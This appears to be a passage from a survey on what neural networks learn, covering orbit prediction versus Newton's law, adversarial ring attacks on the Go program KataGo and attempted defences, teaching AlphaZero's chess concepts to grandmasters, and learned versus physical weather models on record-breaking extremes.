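Good predictions couldn't settle the question, since Kepler's ellipses also give good predictions. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave the network new tasks with very little data. With only a few examples, a learner must fill the gaps using assumptions it already has. For example, a physicist told the force at a few points on an orbit would work out the rest from the masses and distances.

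The researchers began with 100 small artificial tasks in which the right answer was a simple function of the positions, velocities and masses in a solar system, the quantities Newton's laws use. For each task, they trained a separate copy of the network on 100 examples and then compared its answers on other cases. If the network represented solar systems in Newton's terms, it should usually have given similar answers for two systems with similar positions, velocities and masses. Often it didn't, and it gave similar answers for very different systems.

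Next, they trained the network to predict the force itself. It saw the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They repeated this with thousands of simulated systems, then used symbolic regression, a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of the network's predictions and got five different formulas. Three of them were:

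- F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))
- F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)
- F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)).

None of these five formulas makes physical sense. Three of them don't include the distance between the planet and its sun, so the pull would be the same however far apart they were.

The researchers also ran the search program on predictions from a very simple method, which was given the true positions, velocities and masses and predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. The program recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so it wasn't the reason the network's predictions had failed to yield the law. In a simpler universe, with only two bodies of similar mass in each system, the network's predictions still didn't lead to the right law.

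Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample, but that may overstate how regular its predictions are. All five samples came from the predictions of one trained network, so if those predictions had followed a single wrong law, symbolic regression should have found roughly the same formula each time. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, though, even for numbers without a pattern, so getting different formulas doesn't show that the network used different laws. The safer conclusion is that the network's force predictions don't follow any short formula.

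A related experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead learn what they need to predict moves and lose some of the other information about the board. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted a legal next move. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one.

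Training on text about Newton's law of gravity didn't guarantee that a model would use it. The researchers gave three commercial language models from mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the path of a planet and the size of the force at 10 of 450 points, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other points were poor, though the law had surely appeared many times in the training text of all three. The test covered only five solar systems, and a person might not have recognised the numbers as forces either.

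### Objections to the orbit test

One objection is that the test damaged what it was meant to measure. To get force predictions from the network, Vafa and colleagues had to train it further, which changes its weights. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) repeated the experiment on our solar system and compared further training with a method that leaves the network unchanged and tries to read the forces from its internal activity. The second method did better overall, though it had trouble with Venus and Uranus. After further training, the network's forces for Jupiter had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true ones, so they pointed almost exactly the wrong way, as if the sun pushed Jupiter away.

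This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the five formulas as a record of what the network had learned beforehand. It matters less for the practical conclusion, because people often adapt trained networks to new tasks, and they can't rely on the physics a network has learned if the adaptation destroys it. A researcher may also be able to read information from a network that the network itself never uses.

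A second objection concerns how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The tokens don't indicate which bins are neighbours, so the network has to learn during training which positions are close together. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained network had learned this only roughly, with a circular orbit appearing in its internal map as four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't measure distances accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

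Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see and measured how well they could read different quantities from its internal activity, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect reading.

| Past positions visible | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
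|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With a long history, the network had fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did. With only two positions, it had computed the force, as Newton would. The reason is easy to see from the equation of motion. If the time step Δt is short, then approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that is given only the last two positions has to compute something very close to the force to make its prediction, so it isn't surprising to find the force represented inside it.

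This shows that an ordinary transformer can represent a Newtonian force, which makes it harder to blame the type of network for the earlier failure. But Liu and colleagues chose the two-position limit because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more than two positions. Someone looking for an unknown law wouldn't have known what limit to set. The planets also all orbited the same central body, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on that body's mass.

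A simpler reason why Vafa and colleagues' network might not have learned Newton's law is that it could predict the orbits without it. Their simulation left out the planets' pull on each other because it is tiny compared with the sun's. Every planet therefore followed a perfect ellipse, and Kepler's description was correct for every orbit in the training data. The data gave no reason to prefer Newton's law, just as the pairs of numbers in Gao and colleagues' experiment gave no reason to prefer one rule over the other. Only a different kind of case, such as a planet pulled off course by a heavy neighbour, would distinguish Newton's law from Kepler's description.

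The network was also trained only on orbits. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* therefore objects to calling it a foundation model, a term that usually means a large model trained on a great deal of data for many uses. The result is a warning about what accurate prediction can hide, but it is much weaker evidence about what larger models have learned from broader data.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the networks given a long history of positions (Keplerian) predicted later positions more accurately than those that computed forces (Newtonian), because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between them by accuracy on familiar orbits would have picked a Keplerian network. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better on orbits unlike any in its training data.

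## Go and chess: expert judgment learned from self-play

The rules of Go are exact, but a player can know them all and still not know which move is best. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The board allows about 10¹⁷² positions, far too many for a computer to work through, so a strong player needs judgment as well as calculation.

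Computers have learned expert judgment by playing against themselves. The best programs now easily beat human professionals, but they can also lose to opponents that most amateurs would beat.

### How KataGo learns

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began the experiments described here. It combines a neural network with a search program. Given a position, the network estimates who will win and assigns a probability to each possible next move. The search program tries out likely sequences of moves and uses the network's estimates to compare the resulting positions.

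According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), KataGo trains on games it plays against itself. The network learns to propose the moves that the search favored and to predict from each position who went on to win. A new version replaces the current one only if it wins at least 100 of 200 test games. Search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so the network improves by learning from them, and each improvement makes the next search better.

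KataGo's search is explicit calculation, so anyone can read the sequences of moves it tried and check them against the rules. The network's estimate is a learned rule of thumb, a number such as 0.99 given without an explanation. This estimate accounts for much of KataGo's strength, since the network without any search plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players.

The search can't fully check the network, because it stops long before the end of the game and relies on the network's estimate of the positions it reaches. If the network wrongly rates a group of stones as safe, the search will reveal the mistake only if it extends far enough ahead to reach the capture.

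Self-play can leave errors in KataGo's judgment uncorrected, even though it seems ideal by Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an intuition, since the rules never change and every game ends with a clear result. KataGo practises only on the kinds of position it tends to reach itself. If both sides overestimate the safety of the same kind of group, neither has a reason to attack it, and the results of their games won't reveal the error.

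### An opponent trained to find mistakes

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. The program played against copies of KataGo that could not learn from the games, and it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started by playing random moves against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger version whenever it was winning often enough.

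The first weakness it found involved passing. A Go player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. The new program got KataGo, playing without search, to pass when KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. The new program won 99.9% of its games this way, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99.5% after its last move in every game, but it won only three of them.

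The researchers then gave KataGo a fixed rule against passing too early, and the opposing program lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a new opponent against the repaired KataGo, and it won in a different way. Its training took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The table shows the new opponent's results against KataGo without the passing rule. The amount of search is measured in visits, which are roughly the number of positions examined before each move.

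| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move, even on an expensive home computer. More search clearly helped, although the last two rows cover so few games that the difference between them could be chance. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits. Each position was its last chance to win the game. When they let it search with a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

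The opponent is a poor Go player. After more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server, it had a novice's rank. Amateurs can therefore beat a program that beats KataGo, which beats professionals. As in rock-paper-scissors, no single ranking of strength can describe all three results.

### Rings of stones

The opponent first places a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The opponent then surrounds the ring from outside, fills the empty points next to it and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't take them. For most of the game, it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, notes that the estimate can stay high many moves after the game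 is beyond saving.

People can use the same strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the opponent's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on the server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

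Other Go programs have the same weakness. The opponent had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that top human players almost never beat. Human players have since used rings to beat both programs and several others.

Nobody knows exactly why the programs misjudge rings. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that were identical except for one stone that completed a ring. The network's activity differed strongly in a few parts of one late layer, and training KataGo on ring positions changed the same parts. This suggests where the problem lies but not what the network computes there. KataGo's developer proposed that the network uses a local method to judge whether a group is safe, and that this method stops working for larger groups.

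### Why a high average sets no limit on failure

By making a rare kind of position common, the opponent chose the weights in the formula for reliability. The relation between positions and outcomes stayed the same, since a surrounded ring was just as easy to capture during KataGo's training.

A low overall failure rate limits failures on a particular kind of case only if that kind is common enough:

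failure rate on one kind of case ≤ overall failure rate ÷ share of that kind.

Suppose a program loses one in 1,000 ordinary games. If a certain kind of position comes up in a tenth of all those 1,000 games, the program can lose at most 1% of the games that contain it. But if the position comes up in only one game in 1,000, the program could lose every game that contains it and still have the same overall record.

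To exploit such a weakness, an opponent has to find it and then create a position that triggers it. Both are possible in Go because the opponent chooses half the moves. Hospital patients, by contrast, don't choose their symptoms to mislead a sepsis model, so the model's average success on similar patients is more informative. A spam filter's situation is closer to KataGo's, because spammers can keep rewording a message until it gets through.

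Ordinary use may not reveal the weakness either. Many professionals and enthusiasts had practised against KataGo and used it to analyse games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited rings before their program did.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They trained new opponents against each one, because a defence against a known attack may not work against a slightly different one.

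KataGo's developer had introduced one of these defences himself. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, started from positions with rings. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original opponent. But after training further against the improved KataGo, the opponent began winning again with a slightly different ring.

Another opponent found the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two of its stones. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but the capture would repeat an earlier position, which Go forbids. The network's input marks moves that this rule forbids, so the mistake did not come from missing information about the rule.

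Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the current opponent, and the opponent then trained against the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the previous opponent more than 95% of the time with a moderate amount of search.

Finally, the researchers tried a different type of network. KataGo and probably all the other programs known to be vulnerable use convolutional networks, which build up a view of the board from small neighbouring areas. If the fault came from that design, a transformer might not have it, because it can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained a transformer by self-play until it reached a level that *Adversarial policies in Go* describes as "just shy of superhuman".

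None of the defences held up against all the new opponents.

| Defence | New opponent | Visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on rings (December 2023 version) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on rings (December 2023 version) | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice on rings (December 2023 version) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on rings (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
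| Nine-round arms race | Last opponent of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained, ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained, ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, where several of the researchers worked.

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. After the arms race, the separately trained opponent won often when KataGo searched little, but almost never when it searched with 4,096 visits. However, training that opponent took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the KataGo it attacked, and training the last opponent of the race took 26%.

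Almost all the successful opponents used some form of ring, with differences that a human player would consider minor. A person who understands why a ring is in danger can defend any variant, because a group of any shape dies when its last empty neighbouring point is filled. But KataGo's training on one variant carried over poorly to the next. Similarly, after BERT was repaired with HANS-like sentences, it still failed on a kind of passive sentence that the added examples had left out.

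The transformer also lost, so the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks, although a much deeper transformer might still avoid it. Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore strategies it never uses.

A program needs little computing power to learn to resist any one fixed opponent, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defence did during the arms race. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses less computing power by searching for situations a program handles badly instead of training an opponent. That could help defenders, but also attackers. The conference version of Tseng and colleagues' paper,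 published in 2025, still reported no defence that withstood newly trained opponents.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Some of what a network learns from self-play may be knowledge people don't yet have. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that its network represented many of the ideas human players use, though it had trained on no human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

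They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search chose with a sequence it rejected. They then looked for a list of weights v, one for each unit in a layer of the network, that satisfied

v · zₜ(chosen) ≥ v · zₜ(rejected) at every step t.

Here zₜ is the activity of those units after t moves, and the dot means multiplying each unit's activity by its weight and adding up the results. The inequality requires this total to be at least as high along the chosen plan as along the rejected one. Many sets of weights satisfy this condition, so the researchers took the one with the smallest total size, which tends to involve few units. They treated the result as a candidate concept, something AlphaZero's plan was meant to increase. For plans meant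 to avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

Most candidates were of no use for teaching. The researchers tested them by showing example positions to an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one, then checking whether it improved on new examples of the same concept. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the rest because they were not consistently better described using AlphaZero's own games than using human games. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both steps.

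Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved chess puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
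| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the typical chance error) of 0.12. That error looks too small, because each change is a whole number of puzzles, and whole-number changes that fit these counts and this average have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still probably more than luck, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported.

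It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. When the researchers taught the early version of AlphaZero, they compared the concept examples with random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. If another group had studied unrelated AlphaZero games and improved just as much, the specific concepts would not explain the gain.

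Sometimes the solution did show why a move was good. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, so White could later give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose. A player who understands this can tell when the sacrifice will fail, so for this position AlphaZero's judgment now has an explicit justification.

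The concept behind that puzzle is much harder to state. The method produces examples but no written description, and Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what these examples have in common. A grandmaster may learn from them to recognise suitable positions without being able to say why they are suitable, like the nurses who could tell that a baby was ill before they could explain how.

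The scoring also can't distinguish good judgment from a mistake the student shares with AlphaZero, because a move counts as correct if it matches AlphaZero's. If someone used the same method to teach KataGo's judgment of rings, a student who learned to leave endangered rings undefended would get full marks.

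## Weather forecasting: learned patterns and physical equations on record-breaking events

KataGo lost because an opponent steered the game towards positions it had rarely practised. In weather forecasting, unfamiliar conditions arise without an opponent because the climate is warming. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) notes that heat records on land now fall several times more often than they would in a stable climate. Programs that learned from past weather therefore regularly have to forecast temperatures higher than any previously recorded at that place. Forecasters can also use programs built on known physical laws, an alternative that Go players lack.

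### Two kinds of forecast

A physical model divides the atmosphere into a grid, starts from an estimate of its current state, and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move. Each calculation advances the forecast by a short time, and the model repeats it until it reaches the day being forecast. The same equations apply above the highest temperature on record. Forecasters therefore have a reason to trust the model when it predicts 41°C for a city that has never passed 38°C, although it also uses approximations for some processes, such as clouds smaller than a grid cell.

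The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the physical model that researchers usually treat as the standard. Its most detailed single forecast is HRES. ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts with slightly different starting points. If 10 of the 50 predict a record, the estimated chance of a record is 20%.

A learned model is trained on a few decades of past weather instead of being given physical equations. The data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines old observations with a physical model. FourCastNet, an early example, learned to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own output as the next input. Such models run at least 10,000 times faster than physical ones and are often more accurate on the usual average scores.

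Many different rules can fit the same decades of weather but give different predictions for weather hotter or windier than any in the record, just as Newton's law and Kepler's ellipses both fitted the simulated orbits. Researchers therefore expected learned models to fail on unprecedented events. But data on ordinary storms may contain enough information about the physics for a model to predict how a severe one would behave.

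### Removing the strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested that possibility. The lower the air pressure at a tropical cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. The researchers deleted every moment from 1979 to 2015 when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed about a quarter of the data, including nearly all storms in Categories 3 to 5, the top of the hurricane scale. They trained FourCastNet on the rest. For comparison, they trained other copies on the full data and on data with the same amount deleted at random but the strong storms kept.

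The researchers tested the copies on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, which roughly corresponds to Category 5 in ERA5. The copies trained on strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The copies trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When the researchers started these copies from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, the copies forecast that it would weaken.

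In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts from the model copies trained on strong storms reached Category 5, though a little late. The other copies predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, with no sign in their forecasts that anything was wrong.

Ordinary scores did not reveal the fault. All the copies forecast global weather and weak cyclones about equally well. They even forecast the paths of the Category 5 storms equally well, because a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which aren't rare.

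The reduced training data still contained pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics. These did not help FourCastNet forecast Category 5 storms, probably because storms outside the tropics get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, and their winds relate to pressure differently. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. When Sun and colleagues deleted strong tropical cyclones only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic, FourCastNet forecast Category 5 storms in that ocean much better than when it had trained on no strong tropical cyclones, though usually less well than with the full data.

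They also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. Above the lowest layer of air, the pressure difference that pulls air towards a cyclone's centre approximately balances the effects of the storm's rotation and the Earth's:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Here V is the wind speed around the centre, r is the distance from it, Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and f depends on the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts did not satisfy this equation, whether or not FourCastNet had trained on strong storms. The copies trained on the full data therefore forecast severe cyclones without reproducing a basic physical law of cyclones. They could do this because their training data contained similar storms.

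This is the clearest evidence that a learned weather model can fail to extrapolate, because the researchers controlled its training data. But they tested only one fairly old model and one kind of event.

### Unprecedented in Dubai

In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. According to the ERA5 reanalysis, an average of 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours over a square 100 km across. The most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the learned models GraphCast and AIFS both forecast a peak of more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third model, FuXi, got the timing right but forecast less than 33 mm.

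The researchers suggest that the models learned from storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere and applied the result to Dubai, which they call translocation, rather than extrapolating. The training data contained many such storms with as much rain or more. The researchers did not retrain the models without those storms because it would have cost too much, so the evidence is less direct than in the cyclone experiment.

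Whether an event is unprecedented depends on which past events it is compared with. The Dubai storm was far outside the range of past storms in Dubai but well within the range for the hemisphere. The wider comparison may matter more for a model trained on the whole globe, provided that storms elsewhere work in the same way.

### Local records in 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked at far more events. For every grid cell on land outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then collected every case in 2020 that went beyond these values, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. (One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so the number of separate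 events is much smaller.)

The learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all the weather of 2020, but HRES had smaller errors than all three on record-breaking events at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). The learned models forecast too few records and predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records. Their errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken. Results for 2018 were similar. The learned models also tended to fail on the same events, so agreement among them would have been poor evidence that a forecast was right.

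Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. Physical models have no such cap because their equations still apply to more extreme values.

### How averaging hides extremes

All three learned models give a single number for each place and time. Training generally minimizes the squared error of such models, which by itself makes their forecasts less extreme.

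Suppose that, given everything known today, Saturday's high will be 38°C with a probability of 70% and 43°C with a probability of 30%. The record is 41°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 39.5°C:

0.7 × 1.5² + 0.3 × 3.5² = 5.25.

Suppose that on Saturdays with the same weather pattern, the high is 38°C seven times in ten and a record 43°C the other three. Forecasting 38°C every time gives an average squared error of 7.5, and forecasting 43°C gives 17.5. Forecasting the mean, 39.5°C, gives the lowest error, 5.25. A model well trained to minimize this error would therefore forecast 39.5°C every time and never forecast a record.

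A single physical run instead simulates one way the weather could develop. If it gives 43°C on 30% of these Saturdays, it forecasts the right number of records, though not always on the right days. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that comparing the two confuses the type of forecast with its quality.

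Averaging also explains why errors grow with the size of the record. A forecast of 39.5°C is 3.5 degrees too low if the temperature reaches 43°C and 5.5 degrees too low if it reaches 45°C. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that anyone who selects days by how extreme they turned out to be will find this pattern even in a perfect forecast of the average. The pattern alone therefore isn't evidence of a cap.

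However, averaging can't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on records. Suppose the physical run in the example contains no information beyond the stated odds. On the Saturdays that reach 43°C, it is right 30% of the time and 5 degrees too low 70% of the time. Its average error is 3.5 degrees, the same as the learned model's, but its average squared error is 17.5, compared with 12.25 for the learned model. To do better, HRES must have contained more information about those days, been biased towards extremes, or benefited from how the researchers measured errors.

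Evidence suggests that HRES leaned towards extremes for heat. Wessel and colleagues found that, on the heat records of 2022, HRES was above the average of ECMWF's ensemble more than 80% of the time. A typical run should be above that average about half the time.

### Three scores, three rankings

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with three learned models on the records of 2022. Co-author Zhongwei Zhang also led the study of 2020. The table shows how the four models did on heat records at lead times of one to ten days.

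| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

For every 100 heat records, HRES correctly forecast about 53 and raised 99 false alarms, while Aurora correctly forecast 27 and raised 11. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed heatwave does compared with an unnecessary warning.

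Biegert and colleagues tried three ways of scoring that trade-off. One measured squared error only on days when a record fell, and it put HRES ahead, as in the earlier study. But this score ignores false alarms, so it rewards forecasting extremes too often, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

Another version of squared error also counts false alarms. If the forecast is one degree above the record and the actual temperature is one degree below it, the penalty is 3. In the reverse case, a miss, the penalty is 1. By this score, HRES did considerably worse than all the learned models at longer lead times.

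For the last comparison, Biegert and colleagues used the observed weather to convert each model's forecasts into the best probabilities they could support. This removes any tendency to forecast too high or too low and leaves only the information in the forecasts. After this correction, no model was consistently best, though Pangu-Weather was generally worst. The researchers concluded that the models contained roughly the same information about records and differed mainly in calibration. A user would have to make the correction without knowing the outcome, which is harder.

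Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma. They also counted false alarms and compared HRES with GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record. HRES still did better. But in their main tests, they measured the learned models' errors against ERA5 and HRES's errors against ECMWF's own analysis, the estimate of the current weather that HRES starts from.

Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, measuring every model's errors against the same reference data. For heat and cold records in ERA5, the learned models' two-day forecasts had smaller errors than HRES when the reference was ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when it was ECMWF's analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. The evidence for a real weakness in the single-number models is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

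### Ensembles on the heat records of 2022

Newer learned models avoid the averaging problem by producing ensembles of forecasts, as ECMWF does. Each member is one possible outcome, so the ensemble can assign a 30% chance to a record even if its average is below it.

The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For the imaginary Saturdays, always saying 30% scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Always saying 100% scores 0.70, and always saying 0% scores 0.30. Because the score includes the days without a record, exaggeration doesn't pay. The Brier skill is the percentage by which a forecast reduces another forecast's score.

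Wessel and colleagues used this score to compare forecasts over land in 2022 from two learned ensembles, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with those from ECMWF's ensemble. They also included ECMWF's ensemble with a standard statistical correction, because weather services rarely issue the raw output. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and time of day.

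| | ECMWF | ECMWF, corrected | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier skill for records, 72 hours ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Actual records per record forecast | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

The ranges in the second row cover lead times from 12 to 120 hours. ECMWF's raw ensemble gave no warning of about two in five records. The statistical correction fixed most of these complete misses, but the corrected ensemble forecast about 1.4 records for each one that occurred. The learned ensembles had about as few complete misses as the corrected ensemble and forecast nearly the right number of records.

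On 19 July 2022, for example, London broke its heat record. In forecasts made 36 and 12 hours earlier, every member of ECMWF's ensemble was too cool, while the learned ensembles gave a substantial chance of temperatures near the actual one.

These figures compare the forecasts with ECMWF's analysis. Results were mixed when the comparison used ERA5 instead, and ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score for records 72 hours ahead. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 broken records and the analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both.

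Wessel and colleagues therefore also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The learned ensembles again scored better than ECMWF's physical ensemble, with a Brier skill for records of 7% to 10% at 72 hours and 16% to 19% at 84 hours. But they still gave no warning of many local records. About half of the station records were hotter than every learned member forecast, compared with 62% to 63% for ECMWF.

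### Further beyond the record

Beating a record by a tenth of a degree is a mild test. Van Velthoven and colleagues raised the bar in steps, using the threshold

record + k × s,

where s measures how much that month's maximum varies from year to year at that place. With k = 2, a temperature has to exceed the record by two standard deviations. They counted records from 1979 to 2021 and compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's in 2022.

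Their main score also takes into account how far the temperature goes past the threshold:

score = ∫ (F(z) − H(z))² dz, over all temperatures z above the threshold.

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, and H(z) is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better. On a day that stays below the threshold, H(z) is 1 for every z above the threshold, so any probability the forecast gave to temperatures above the threshold makes the score worse.

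In two-day heat forecasts, the learned ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than ECMWF's ensemble at the record and 55% to 62% better at k = 2. If their forecasts were capped, their advantage should have been smaller at k = 2 than at the record.

However, most of the advantage came from days on which the temperature did not pass the threshold. ECMWF's ensemble predicted more than eight times as many heat events at k = 2 as occurred according to ERA5, and the learned ensembles had fewer false alarms. Only 28 cases passed this threshold, and some of them were probably from the same heatwave. For those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were about 18% worse than ECMWF's on a score that covers the full range of temperatures.

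The choice of reference data may also partly explain the false alarms. ECMWF's model has a slightly different climate from ERA5, so a temperature that is normal in one can count as extreme in the other. Measured against ECMWF's analysis, three of the four learned ensembles generally did worse than ECMWF's ensemble at the heat record itself, but most results still turned in their favour further out.

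The evidence for cold is stronger in one respect, because the learned ensembles also did better than ECMWF's ensemble on events that actually happened. On the 203 events that passed k = 2, WeatherNext 2's average score two days ahead was 0.38, about half of ECMWF's 0.74 (lower is better). For wind, GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, did worse than ECMWF's ensemble throughout. WeatherNext 2 and another learned ensemble did better than ECMWF's two days ahead but worse at k = 2 ten days ahead. Only one of the four learned ensembles did better throughout.

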